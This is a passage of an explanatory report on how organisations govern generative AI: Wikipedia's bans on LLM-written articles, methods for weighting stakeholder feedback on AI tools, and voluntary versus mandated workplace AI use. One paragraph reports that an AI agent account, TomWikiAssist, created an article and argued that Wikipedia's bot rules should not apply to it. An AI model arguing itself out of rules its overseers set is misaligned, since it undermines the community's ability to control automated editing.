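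- citations to papers that don't exist, or to unrelated ones, such as research on beetles in an article about computer science.

These signs are well chosen because they are evidence of missing review as well as of AI use. Anyone who had read the page and opened its sources before posting it would have deleted the chatbot's greeting and noticed that some sources were about beetles. Administrators therefore don't have to work out whether a person or an AI wrote an ordinary-looking sentence, which is harder.

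A contributor can easily remove the same signs, for example by deleting the greeting, and leave every invented fact in place. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing warns that tidying up bold type or odd formatting may only make the deeper problems harder to detect. G15 uses only the clearest signs in that guide, so it misses a fluent page with real, relevant-looking sources that don't support the text.

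Those pages may be the more serious problem. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new editors, checked its participants' work and described the results in *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. In articles flagged as AI-written, nearly every cited sentence tended to fail verification, meaning the cited source didn't contain the claim. Cleaning up an article took longer than writing it had. As with court filings, a quick search won't reveal that a real source doesn't support the text.

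### From reviewing AI text to banning it

Editors struggled to agree on anything broader than deletion. Two comprehensive proposals failed, although most people in the discussions thought AI text was a threat. On 24 November 2025, editors adopted a very short guideline against using language models "to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It did not prohibit them from having a chatbot rewrite half of an existing article.

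The English edition closed that gap on 20 March 2026 with a guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reproduces the guideline, which has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after human review, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to translate articles from Wikipedia's other language editions if they follow a separate set of rules. Quartz adds that translators must know the source language well enough.

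Suppose an editor has written a paragraph about a Victorian bridge. She can ask a chatbot to fix the grammar and then accept the changes she agrees with. She has to compare the two versions, because the chatbot might change "may have been designed by" to "was designed by", and her source supports only the first. She can't ask it to write the next paragraph, even if she plans to check every sentence.

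That last restriction separates Wikipedia from most organisations with a review rule. In the European Union, a publisher could drop the AI label from a paragraph after a careful check by a competent editor, but on Wikipedia that check no longer makes the same paragraph acceptable. Conscientious experts lose a useful tool, and some good text never gets written. The argument for the ban is that other volunteers can't tell whether an expert checked the text, a problem open-source maintainers also face.

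The immediate reason for the guideline was workload. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes an editor as saying that more and more administrative reports concerned language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed". AI agents were another concern. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, told Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down* (Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier, 2026) reports that in March 2026 editors blocked TomWikiAssist, an account that identified itself as an agent running on Claude. It had created an article and argued that Wikipedia's rules for bots shouldn't apply to it.

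Quartz reports the vote as 40 to 2, while Adair writes that more than 40 editors took part. Wikipedia settles such questions by judging consensus, so there was no official ballot. The Signpost's article on the guideline calls the consensus "SNOW-like", Wikipedia jargon for a result so one-sided that further debate is pointless.

Some supporters of the new rule had reasons that would still apply if AI models improved. Barkeep49, an influential editor, told Adair that it matters to Wikipedians that people write the content. David Lovett, another veteran, thought the rule wasn't strict enough. It covers only the English edition. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* reports that the Spanish edition already had a ban, without the English rule's allowances for copyediting and translation.

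### Clearing up old edits

A ban does not remove AI text already in articles. Wikipedia's guideline *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* now lets editors undo a series of edits without reviewing each one if two conditions are met. First, the person who made the edits must be blocked for AI use, be inactive, or agree to the cleanup, or other editors must have agreed that removal is appropriate. Second, the edits must match the timing and pattern of ones that were very likely AI-generated. If the suspected editor was the only significant author of a page, an administrator can delete it after five days, during which anyone may object.

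Some accurate text will be removed too. Any editor can restore it, but only by taking responsibility for it, which means closely checking the content and its sources and reworking it where needed. This is the only way human review can still save AI-written article text, and a named volunteer has to do it. If checking each of a suspect's 200 edits took 20 minutes, the full review would take about 67 hours. The guideline lets volunteers review only the passages somebody wants to restore.

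In August 2026 editors also changed the deletion criterion. It now covers "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages" and lists more technical signs, according to *Again and Again* (Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49, 2026). The new wording no longer mentions human review, so an author presumably cannot defend an obviously AI-generated page by saying she checked it. It remains somewhat unclear how the criterion applies to code, such as page templates.

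Software now catches some of this text earlier. An automatic filter has looked for possible AI writing since December 2025, and another has looked for AI-sourced citations since September 2026. Since 24 September 2026, the English edition's visual editor has warned people who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden metadata. Well-meaning newcomers see the warning before anyone else has to clean up, but people who retype the text won't see it.

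### Were readers heard?

Readers hardly took part in any of these decisions. The foundation's direct evidence from them about the summaries came from eight test sessions and two weeks of clicks by people with an unusual browser extension. The discussion that stopped the test was open to everyone, but a reader had to know it existed and follow a long argument full of Wikipedia's abbreviations. People who find the dopamine article too hard are probably the least likely to do that.

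Editors represented readers' interest in not being misled. They were right that readers can't easily protect themselves from a false summary, and they had found errors. They had less to offer on readers' other interest, which is understanding the article. Readers who give up on an article usually leave without saying why, so their reasons are hard to interpret. In an October 2025 report, the foundation attributed a decline in traffic to generative AI and social media. That could mean that readers want AI summaries and get them elsewhere, or only that search engines now show an answer before anyone reaches Wikipedia.

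In a better test, editors could have picked 300 difficult articles and corrected the summaries before release, which would take 75 hours at 15 minutes each. The foundation could then have shown the corrected summaries to half of a group of volunteer readers and asked the whole group a few questions about the subjects. Comparing the two halves' answers would have shown whether the summaries helped people understand, and the corrections would have given a first estimate of how often the model was wrong.

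The March 2026 guideline also makes the readability problem harder to solve. It allows basic copyedits but doesn't allow editors to have a model rewrite a difficult article in plain English, even if an expert checks every line. Anyone who wants an easier article on dopamine has to write it by hand, and this kind of slow work has held back Simple English Wikipedia.

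## Weighting feedback by closeness to the work and exposure to harm

When an organisation collects feedback on an AI tool, extra weight may be due to people who know more about how the tool performs, or to people who have more to lose if it goes wrong. These are often different people. For example, Wikipedia's editors could find the faults in its AI summaries, but readers were the people the summaries might have misled.

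In a hypothetical housing benefit office, an AI tool drafts replies to simple enquiries, such as how to change an address, and caseworkers check the drafts. Managers want to extend the tool to letters about disputed payments. The caseworkers know best how often the drafts are wrong. A recipient has never seen a draft, but she could lose her rent money if a letter gives the wrong appeal deadline.

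### Giving more weight to people who know more

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method for weighting experts by tested knowledge. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes it. An analyst asks experts about something nobody can yet measure, such as how toxic a new substance is to humans. She also asks calibration questions, whose answers she knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a median estimate, a low figure and a high figure. In the expert's judgment, the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low figure and a 5% chance of being above the high one.

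If an expert judges her own uncertainty well, about one true answer in ten should fall outside her ranges. The chance that such an expert would miss at least three out of ten is 7%, and the chance that she would miss at least five is 0.2%. An expert's accuracy score is roughly this probability for the number she missed. A second score rewards narrow ranges, because an estimate that a hazard has reached between 3% and 90% of a population isn't much use. The model multiplies the two scores to get her weight, but gives zero weight to anyone whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off.

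The cut-off can leave most experts with no weight, as it did for seven of the nine in a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes. Across 33 studies, only 87 of 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. When researchers set the weights using some calibration questions and tested them on the others, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways to combine experts' answers into a single prediction. Weighting the experts' full ranges by performance improved predictions by 58% over a plain average of their median guesses. Weighting the ranges equally improved predictions by 29%, so an office could get half the benefit without ranking anyone.

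Closeness to the work is only a stand-in for this kind of tested knowledge, and possibly a poor one. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested 123 experts at six workshops on subjects such as public health and weed ecology. They first rated each other's expertise, in some workshops after introductions of about a minute. The experts' ratings of each other closely matched their self-ratings and tended to rise with years of experience, but did not correlate significantly with accuracy in any workshop. Similarly, *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* found that neither work experience nor a focus on wound care significantly affected people's accuracy, although a relevant formal qualification did.

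The benefits office could therefore test its staff's knowledge instead of assuming that caseworkers know best. It could ask staff to estimate how many of last month's 1,000 drafts needed a correction to a date or an amount, and how many recipients wrote again within two weeks, then compare the estimates with its records. A manager who reads the monthly figures might be more accurate than a caseworker who mainly remembers the worst drafts.

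The test can't show whether faster replies justify 30 wrong letters a month. Colson and Cooke apply the model to quantities, not to preferences.

### Giving more weight to people with more at stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes. A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to her interests, which include far more than money. Feeling strongly about an issue doesn't by itself give her a stake. On this view, one person, one vote is a special case, fair when stakes are roughly equal, as in a national election.

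Suppose ten office staff would each gain one unit of well-being from a tool and three recipients would each lose five. With one vote each, the tool wins by 10 to 3, although it does more harm than good. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's gain or loss, the tool loses by 15 to 10. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that such voting always ranks the options by total benefit, and the total can give extra weight to people who are badly off. The proof assumes that people vote according to their interests and that somebody has measured the stakes. An office could only estimate the stakes, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey only want people with more at stake to have more power, which doesn't require exact proportions.

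They reject giving extra votes to people with more technical knowledge. An expert may know whether a tool will work without understanding or caring what other people need from it. She should influence the decision by persuading the people who vote. They allow an exception when everybody has the same interests and differs only in what they know, but managers and benefit recipients hardly have the same interests.

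The office also has to assess stakes separately for each pair of options. A recipient may not care whether AI drafts a letter about her new address, but care a great deal whether it drafts one about a disputed payment. A survey question about "AI drafting" in general would hide that difference.

In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) agree that votes should reflect how much a decision affects each person, but object to adjusting the weights to promote social justice. They also reject Goodin and Tanasoca's (2014) proposal to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. That proposal has some appeal in an office, where nearly every software decision affects the managers. Recipients could save their votes for disputed payments, while managers would have to spread theirs across the year's decisions.

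In reply to the worry that stake weights favour people with a lot of money involved, Angell and Huseby argue that the sum doesn't determine the strength of the interest. They say a billionaire's investment may matter less than a poor community's way of life. By the same reasoning, £200,000 saved in staff time wouldn't automatically outweigh a few families' rent.

### A worked example

Suppose the office asks all three groups to rate extending the tool from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour). It also scores each group from 0 to 3 on closeness to the work and on exposure to harm, and tries two ways of combining those scores into a weight.

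| Group | View | Closeness | Exposure | Weight if multiplied | Weight if added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | +2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Caseworkers | +1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Recipients | −2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With the multiplied weights, the average is (1 × 2 + 6 × 1 + 0 × −2) / 7, or about +1.14, which looks like solid support. With the added weights, it is (2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 3 × −2) / 10, or +0.3.

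Multiplying the scores gives no weight to the people most at risk. The recipients have the highest exposure score in the table, but their zero for closeness cancels it, so the result would still be +1.14 if all of them expected to be evicted. Multiplying makes sense in Cooke's model, where a narrow range is worthless if it is usually wrong, but a recipient's rent is just as important whether or not she understands the software.

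The recipients' closeness score of zero is debatable. They have never drafted a reply, but they know whether the replies they received made sense. If the office raised the score to 1, the multiplied result would fall from +1.14 to +0.2. One person filling in the table could make that change without much thought.

Adding the scores keeps the recipients in the calculation but still gives caseworkers extra weight for their knowledge, which Brighouse and Fleurbaey oppose. With exposure scores alone as weights, the average is −0.33. But this average may count exposure twice, since a recipient's −2 probably already reflects how much she could lose. If each group could only vote for or against, the exposure weights would produce a three-to-three tie.

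The office would do better to ask about facts and preferences separately. The staff who did best on the test questions could estimate how many disputed-payment letters would be wrong with and without the tool. The office could then ask recipients whether they would accept, say, four wrong letters in 100 instead of three to get an answer in three days instead of 12. Caseworkers' knowledge would still influence the outcome. Burgman and colleagues found that structured discussion improved every group's average accuracy, so the staff should compare their estimates before settling on a figure.

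No study appears to have tested any of these weighting schemes on decisions about workplace AI. The evidence for Cooke's model comes from factual estimates, and the case for stake weights is a philosophical argument supported by a theorem. An organisation with 40 similar offices could have half of them decide by a plain average of views and half by the two separate questions, then compare incorrect letters, complaints and reply times after six months.

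### Letting an exposed group block the decision

The office could add a rule that blocks any proposal a highly exposed group rates below −1. Recipients have the highest exposure score and rate the extension −2, so the rule would block it whatever the average. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count a veto as a form of power, so giving one to the people with the largest stakes fits their principle.

A veto depends on how the office defines the groups. Suppose 70 of 100 recipients have simple claims and score 0, while 30 have disputed payments and score −2. The average across all 100 is −0.6, so the extension goes ahead. If the office treats the 30 as a separate group, they block it. The office should define the groups before it asks for views, and should base the groups on what the tool could do to people.

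A veto can also keep a bad system in place. Recipients may reject a tool that makes fewer mistakes than overworked caseworkers, perhaps because nobody has told them how many letters are wrong now. A veto should block only the proposal they rejected. The office could then propose a version that never drafts appeal deadlines, or one that has a caseworker check each letter against the claimant's file. Resubmitting the same proposal every month until recipients give up would defeat the purpose of the veto.

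### What companies have done with employee feedback

Companies' actual methods are much looser than these schemes. In 2025, IBM joined a group of companies that met regularly to discuss employees' views on AI. The organisers included Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on responsible AI, and Chief Executives for Corporate Purpose (CECP), a business network. According to Partnership on AI's *How IBM’s Responsible Technology Team Created Multiple Avenues for Employee Feedback*, IBM also interviewed selected employees about how they wanted AI used in their jobs.

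*When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits* (Partnership on AI, June 2026) reports that employees interviewed at IBM wanted clarity, support and a chance to shape how AI affects their roles. The account comes from two IBM leaders, one of whom had led the interviews. Partnership on AI's summary concludes that acting on feedback builds trust, but it names no tool or rule that IBM changed because of the interviews.

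A second company in the group, EXL, provides data and AI services and has more than 65,000 employees. It developed a survey of 5,500 of them about its rules for using AI. Partnership on AI's *How EXL integrated employee feedback into its AI governance framework* reports that the company used the answers to improve its governance processes, though the summary again gives no example. An EXL lawyer quoted in CECP's *Chief Executives for Corporate Purpose and Partners Lead Cross-Sector Collaboration* (2025) called the programme "an additional change management tool", which suggests that feedback can help win staff over as well as give them influence.

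The same release reports two more concrete results at unnamed companies. A "major tech firm" turned its listening sessions into five training programmes, and a manufacturer created a company-wide assessment of its starting position on AI. Neither result involved employees stopping a tool or narrowing its use.

The clearest change at IBM came from an earlier project, AskHR, a chatbot for questions about staff benefits introduced in 2017. IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, told Fortune (2024) that the company had treated it as a technical change and "nobody used it". Fortune reports that after asking employees what they wanted, IBM made the answers shorter and more personal, and added help with job transfers and practice for difficult conversations such as performance reviews. IBM hardly needed to weight the feedback, because the employees who knew whether an answer was useful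 were also the ones who would suffer if it was wrong.

IBM says that employee-led groups, formed around a shared interest or background, also inform its AI ethics board. The board and its representatives in the business units still have the most responsibility for reviewing risky uses, so the groups can give input but apparently can't veto decisions.

Partnership on AI's *AI-Implementing Companies*, which draws on journals and interviews from workers in India, sub-Saharan Africa and the United States, recommends treating workers as experts in their own roles and using their input to decide which problems need AI at all, as well as which product to buy. It also recommends that workers be able to speak without fear of retaliation. These recommendations mostly concern closeness to the work, and none of them assigns weights to feedback. In *For AI-Using Organizations*, Partnership on AI acknowledges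 that knowledge of best practice is still preliminary and that its advice draws partly on untried theory.

### When insiders defend their jobs

A caseworker who fears the tool will replace her has a reason to exaggerate its faults. Managers who have promised savings may have the opposite bias. The office can correct for much of this bias by checking claims. If a caseworker says the tool often gets overpayments wrong, someone can compare 50 drafts with the files.

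Her fear of losing her job still gives her a claim to be heard on what happens to her work, but it shouldn't make her estimate of the error rate more credible. A survey that collects only an overall score mixes estimates of accuracy with concerns about jobs.

Workers who fear AI also aren't always hostile to it. Reich, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption*, surveyed 2,257 employees. Those who felt that AI was adding to their tasks and responsibilities tended to use it more often. Those who saw it as a threat to their status tended to use it less, though this association was inconsistent. The survey shows only associations and didn't examine whether feedback was honest, so it gives an office no grounds for discounting feedback from worried employees.

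### When the people at risk are hard to reach

Companies don't always hear from even their own staff. Benzing (2026) reports in *Research Drop* on a Microsoft survey of 1,800 employees in several industries. Two-thirds felt they had enough opportunities to give feedback on AI, but only 52% of those without management roles did, and daily users were more likely than monthly users to be asked regularly for their views. In nearly every industry, the most common channels were informal conversations and team meetings, which don't include benefit recipients.

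If the office emails 2,000 recipients and 60 reply, it will probably hear least from people who have moved, can't read English well or are dealing with an eviction. Phoning a random 100, with interpreters where necessary, would cost more but show much more accurately what recipients as a whole think. The office should also contact recipients who have already received a wrong letter.

Missing feedback can easily be mistaken for approval. If the office enters a missing recipient score as 0, the weighted average rises from +0.3 to +0.9. If it leaves recipients out, the average rises to about +1.29. A veto rule fails too, because a group with no score can't trigger it by scoring below −1. The office should require a score from every highly exposed group before it extends the tool.

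For people who can't represent themselves, Brighouse and Fleurbaey suggest trustees, chosen as the people most likely to take proper account of their interests. A relative or an independent adviser might speak for a recipient with severe dementia. A caseworker would be a poor choice if the tool would halve her workload. Most recipients can speak for themselves, so a welfare charity's opinion should only supplement theirs.

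### When someone picks the weights to fit the decision

The added weights treat one point of exposure as equal to one point of closeness, but nothing in the data requires this. If exposure counts *k* times as much as closeness, the average view in the example is

(5 − 2*k*) / (4 + 6*k*).

At *k* = 1 this gives the +0.3 in the worked example. The result is zero at *k* = 2.5 and negative above that. A manager who wants the extension can choose *k* = 2 and an opponent *k* = 3, and both can present the result as a calculation.

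The office can make this harder by publishing the weights before it collects views, and by having caseworkers and recipients help set them. It should also report the result under several values of *k*. If reasonable values give opposite answers, the groups disagree, and someone has to make the decision and defend it. Cooke's model leaves less room for discretion because it sets the weights from test results, but someone still has to pick the test questions, and a manager could ask mostly about costs, which managers know best.

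### Handling incident reports separately

Suppose a caseworker reports that the tool gave a recipient the wrong appeal deadline, two months instead of one. If the office scores this report as −2 and combines it with 200 opinions that average +1, the average falls only to about +0.99, even though the report may describe a fault in dozens of letters.

The number of people who share an opinion matters because it helps show what a group wants, but a single accurate incident report can justify stopping part of a tool, whoever sends it. If someone reports that a letter drafted by the tool gave the wrong deadline, the office should check the letter and, if the report is right, stop the tool from drafting deadlines. It should then look for the same mistake in other letters and contact those recipients before their deadlines pass. The reporter's closeness to the work may help the office decide which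 report to check first, but a recipient who knows nothing about the tool can be right about her own deadline.

This requires a separate channel open to recipients as well as staff. Partnership on AI's *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* (2023) come close by recommending transparent grievance procedures in which people, not software, make the decisions. When the office asks recipients about the tool again, it can include the number of confirmed incidents in the facts it gives them.

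## Voluntary AI use with training and support, compared with mandates

A caseworker who thinks a drafting tool makes too many mistakes can say so in a survey. If using the tool is voluntary, she can also stop using it, and her managers will have to improve it or show her a better use for it. If her employer requires AI use or counts it in her performance review, she will probably keep using the tool whatever she thinks of it, so the usage figures won't reflect her opinion.

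Assist, the UK government's AI tool for its communicators, is a well-documented example of voluntary use with support, though most of the documentation comes from the government's own communications profession.

### How the Assist team won users

Government Communications' *The People Factor* (2025) sets out the team's method, called Adopt, Sustain, Optimise.

The Adopt stage runs up to a person's first use of the tool. To get access, a communicator signs up, answers questions about her experience and confidence with AI, and completes a mandatory course. The team tracked how many people dropped out at each step, and interviewed some who had been invited but hadn't signed up. Some of them saw the tool as having little relevance to their roles, so the team began to describe uses for a range of jobs.

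The Sustain stage aims to make using Assist a habit, which needs a prompt, such as a browser bookmark, and a reward, such as relief at finishing a dull task sooner. The team ran short webinars on particular communications tasks and gave directors of communications early access so they could plan how their staff would use Assist. The team counted use as sustained if someone logged in at least once a week.

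The Optimise stage deals with how well people use the tool. The course compares the AI model to an enhanced form of predictive text, so that users can work out for themselves that it may be bad at maths. The guide also advises leaders to praise staff who mention that they fact-checked an output. This is good advice, because praise for frequent use alone gives staff no reason to check outputs.

Staff may still feel some pressure to use AI. In its cheat sheet for senior leaders, Government Communications suggests putting Assist in personal development plans and recognising effective use in development discussions. A junior officer with an AI goal in her plan may doubt that she is free to ignore the tool. *The People Factor* also acknowledges that a sceptical leader might direct a team to use a tool because her own superiors want her to promote it.

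### What does the "70% adoption rate" measure?

By May 2025, Assist had reached more than 200 government organisations. More than half of all government communicators had used it, 70% had completed the training, and over 30% of users logged in each week. The guide also reports a "70% adoption rate", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that more than half had used the tool.

Government Communications' *Accelerating content creation for government communicators* bases the rate on over 4,500 Assist users out of 6,500 potential users, or about 70%. The same share had completed the course that gives people access, so the rate probably counts everyone with access, including some who had never opened the tool. "More than half" could be a cautious description of 70% only if nearly everyone who took the course went on to use Assist, but the team's own chart shows people dropping out between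 the training and the first login.

The weekly figure of 30% is a share of users, not of all communicators. Thirty per cent of 4,500 users is 1,350 people, or 21% of the profession. If "users" means only the half of communicators who had tried the tool, the figure is 975 people, or 15%. Either way, most communicators were not using Assist every week.

The average user reportedly saved about three hours a week, and the projected saving was £5.5 million a year. If all 4,500 users saved that much time for 44 weeks, each hour saved would be worth about £9, which is less than the minimum wage. If only the 1,350 weekly users did, each hour would be worth about £31, so the projection was probably based on regular users.

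The guide reports that sign-ups rose by 636% after the team emailed communicators, and that training completion rose by 180% after a reminder. These are relative changes, so a rise from 1% to 7.4% would count as an increase of about 636%. The guide's notes call the comparisons "crude" because the team compared the weeks before and after each email and could not rule out other causes, such as word of mouth. The team also ran a randomised trial of different emails, but had not finished analysing it when the guide came out.

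### Newer figures and outside checks

Later figures are higher but no clearer. In October 2025, Civil Service's *Government Communications scoop National AI Award* (2025) reported that 6,500 communicators used Assist, which would be the whole profession. In July 2026, OECD's *Government Communication Service Assist* (2026) put the figure at more than 90% of the 6,500. The same page repeats that over 70% had taken the mandatory course and that over 30% of users logged in each week. The page probably combines a new headline figure with old details, since more than 90% can't be using a tool that requires a course only about 70% have taken.

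Access has clearly grown, but it is unknown whether regular use has grown as much. An earlier announcement, Government Communication Service's *Introducing Assist*, gave a figure of 2,700 people in 174 organisations. The current official page, Government Communications' *Supporting communicators with generative AI*, describes daily use across hundreds of organisations but gives no percentage.

The main outside check on Assist is an April 2025 government service assessment, *Government Communications Service Assist (formerly called GCS Co-Pilot)* (2025). The panel gave Assist a green rating on all 14 points of the government's Service Standard, which include security, accessibility and research with users. It recommended more research on how people's confidence with AI affects their use of the tool. The assessment didn't measure whether communicators' work got faster or better, and no independent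 evaluation of that appears to have come out since.

The figure of three hours a week comes from users' own estimates, and the guide warns that people often overestimate how much time a tool saves them. The team planned timed comparisons with a control group, but the guide reports no results from them.

### Why volunteers make a tool look better

People who choose to use a tool usually differ from those who don't. Many people who signed up for Assist already had experience and confidence with AI, so their results may not apply to colleagues who didn't sign up.

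Suppose an office has 1,000 staff, and an AI tool would save two hours a week for each of the 300 who are keen to use it and half an hour for each of the other 700. If only the keen staff join the pilot, the average saving is two hours. A manager who multiplies that by 1,000 would expect the office to save 2,000 hours a week, but it would save only 950 if everyone used the tool.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is useful because the pilot included randomly chosen staff as well as volunteers. In late 2024 the department had 1,000 licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. About 700 went to volunteers and about 300 to the randomly chosen staff.

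The department asked licence holders to keep a diary of their Copilot use for a week, and analysed 300 diaries. Volunteers wrote 82% of them, which means roughly 35% of volunteers sent a usable diary, compared with 18% of randomly chosen staff. Volunteers had to agree to take part in the evaluation to get a licence, which probably explains some of the gap. The survey was meant to cover everyone, but its results still mostly describe people who had asked for the tool.

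Among those who replied, volunteers were no more satisfied than randomly chosen staff. This suggests that people who haven't volunteered may still like the tool once they have it. However, only about 54 randomly chosen people replied, and those who never opened Copilot may have been the least likely to fill in a diary about it.

The time savings estimated from the diaries also depend heavily on what the evaluators count. The estimate for brainstorming with Copilot fell from 2.1 hours saved per task to half an hour when the analysts counted as lost the time spent on unused outputs and on tasks people did only because they had Copilot.

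Diary writers reported saving time on data analysis, but when people were observed doing a set Excel task, Copilot users took about 25 minutes and non-users about 20 and a half. The Copilot users' answers were less accurate. This is weak evidence, because only 11 people took part across four such tasks. The department found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, though it had collected little data on that question.

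Other governments' trials face the same problem. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Methodological limitations* acknowledges that participants in its Copilot trial nominated themselves, which biased the sample. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* describes a method for estimating what would have happened without the tool, adjusting for factors such as age, grade and job category. Those adjustments help, but colleagues of the same age and grade can still differ a lot in how much they like new software. An employer could avoid the problem by offering the tool to a random half of staff, then comparing everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used it.

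### Employers that count AI use

Duolingo, the language-learning company, tried a mandate. In an April 2025 memo quoted by Willison (2025), its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, told employees that AI use would count in hiring and performance reviews, and that teams would get more staff only if they couldn't automate more of their work.

A year later, Duolingo had dropped AI use from performance reviews. In *‘I’m not going to force you’*, Munis (2026) reports von Ahn's explanation that employees had begun to ask whether the company wanted them to use AI for its own sake. He said the company had been pushing something that in some cases didn't fit, and that what mattered was doing the job as well as possible. In his experience, AI-written code could be hard to debug, and AI was not reliable at writing Duolingo's stories. Public anger may also have contributed, since some longtime users had said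 they were deleting the app.

Other companies still put some pressure on employees to use AI. TechSpot lists Meta, Google, Microsoft and Shopify among those that assess employees on AI use. Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports that 30% of the 30 departments surveyed had issued a general instruction to staff to use AI, up from 10% a year earlier. The headline calls this a requirement, but staff may face no penalty for ignoring a general instruction.

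Meta made "AI-driven impact" a focus of its performance reviews for 2026, according to Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese commentary that draws on other outlets. An employee later built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 staff and named the 250 heaviest AI users. It counted tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and suppliers charge for. The top user used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, worth roughly $1.4 million at list prices. The leaderboard closed two days after it became public. It wasn't an official target, but employees who knew their reviews would cover AI had an obvious reason to care about their rank.

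Usage scores can also be unfair to people who are away from work. Meta laid off nearly 8,000 people in May 2026, and Huxiu reports that 26 employees are suing. They allege that the company considered AI activity in the layoffs and kept counting it during sick leave and maternity leave. Whether or not this is true, someone who is away for three months of a six-month period will have about half the total usage of a colleague who uses AI at the same rate.

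There is a reasonable argument for pushing people to use AI. Some underestimate a tool because they have never tried it, and a team may work better if everyone uses the same system. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, described an engineer who spent as much on tokens as he earned and produced five to ten times as much work. Five times the output would easily justify doubling the cost of an engineer. But Bosworth picked the example, and an enthusiast's results are weak evidence of what a reluctant colleague would achieve. None of these employers appears to have published evidence that requiring AI use raised output.

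### When staff use AI to raise a score

Counting AI use can lead staff to use it in ways that raise the count without helping their work. Suppose a communications officer has ten tasks a week that AI does well, and her manager sets a target of 30 uses a week. She can meet it by also asking for 20 summaries that nobody will read. Her manager sees her AI use triple, but she has done no more useful work and has wasted some time.

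Amazon ranked employees by their activity on its AI platform, and Huxiu reports that some raised their scores by running useless tasks. Amazon closed the ranking. In new guidelines published on 27 October 2026, Amazon warned engineers that heavy AI use doesn't necessarily mean better work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*. Amazon also says using token counts as performance targets can drive up costs, according to Tech Times UK's *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (2026).

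Amazon hasn't made AI optional, though. The guidelines put it "at the center of software engineering practice". *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the company still sees a role for usage figures. They can be useful for finding a team that lacks access or needs help, as long as nobody's pay depends on them.

The marketing software company Omnisend rewards results instead. Munis reports that the company planned raises of 2% to 4% for outstanding AI users, judged on the time and money they save, their tangible results, and how widely others adopt their methods. Using AI for pointless tasks wouldn't earn a raise, but someone has to estimate the savings, and employees who want a raise have a reason to overstate them. The scheme also gives nothing to an employee who saves the same amount of time without AI, for example by cancelling an unneeded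 report.

Voluntary programmes can lead to pointless AI use too. People did some of the tasks in the Copilot diaries only because they had Copilot. Weekly logins, the Assist team's measure of sustained use, would also be easy to inflate if managers set targets for them.

### A voluntary programme at CGI

CGI, an IT services company, describes its generative AI programme as entirely voluntary, with no targets. In Sync NI's *AI as a people strategy*, the programme's leader reports that the company offered the tools to all its teams, along with training, coaching and groups where colleagues help each other. ChatGPT alone had more than 18,000 active users.

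In the company's survey, nine in ten employees reported a benefit to their health and wellbeing, 71% of users reported a greater sense of achievement at work, and 65% said they were happier. Some neurodiverse colleagues said the tools made them less anxious. The Department for Business and Trade similarly found that neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with Copilot than other staff, so the benefit to neurodiverse staff may well be real.

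The survey can't show how much AI improved wellbeing across the company. People who found the tools stressful could stop using them, which is good for them but means that a survey of users mostly reaches satisfied people. CGI also reports no comparison group or response rate. The programme does show that a large company can get thousands of people to use AI without a mandate.

### Unapproved tools

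If an employer offers no good tool, some staff will use their own. An employee might paste a client's contract into a personal chatbot account, where her employer has no control over the data. Unapproved use, often called shadow AI, can also defeat a review rule. This happened at Butler Snow, where the lawyer who signed the motions didn't know that ChatGPT had been used.

A case study from CIPD, a professional body for human resources, describes a large company referred to as LargeCo. In early 2024, LargeCo gave one of its teams an approved AI writing assistant, partly to reduce the risk of shadow AI. The head of one team told staff that they could choose whether to use AI, but asked those who did to use this tool because it was secure and drew on the company's own content.

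Few people were enthusiastic. Leaders had suggested that staff could produce essential documents in half a day, but only a small group saved time. By the end of the research the company was considering dropping the assistant, partly because a better tool was on its way. One person involved in the project concluded that "you cannot force people to use a tool" if they get no value from it. The study gives no figures for unapproved use before or after, so it is unclear whether the assistant replaced any of it.

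LargeCo also made it harder to find out what was wrong. The supplier's surveys asked staff whether they agreed, for example, that the tool made work more enjoyable. When outside researchers designed another survey, the company removed their questions about autonomy and the demands of the job. One employee still said that the tool had created a lot of administrative work, and worried about losing the ability to think independently.

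A mandate without a good approved tool could make shadow AI worse. Huxiu reports second-hand that some Chinese technology firms don't pay for AI, and that employees there who want to keep up buy their own subscriptions for up to 2,000 yuan a month. If they use those accounts for work, their employers may know little about what they enter into them.

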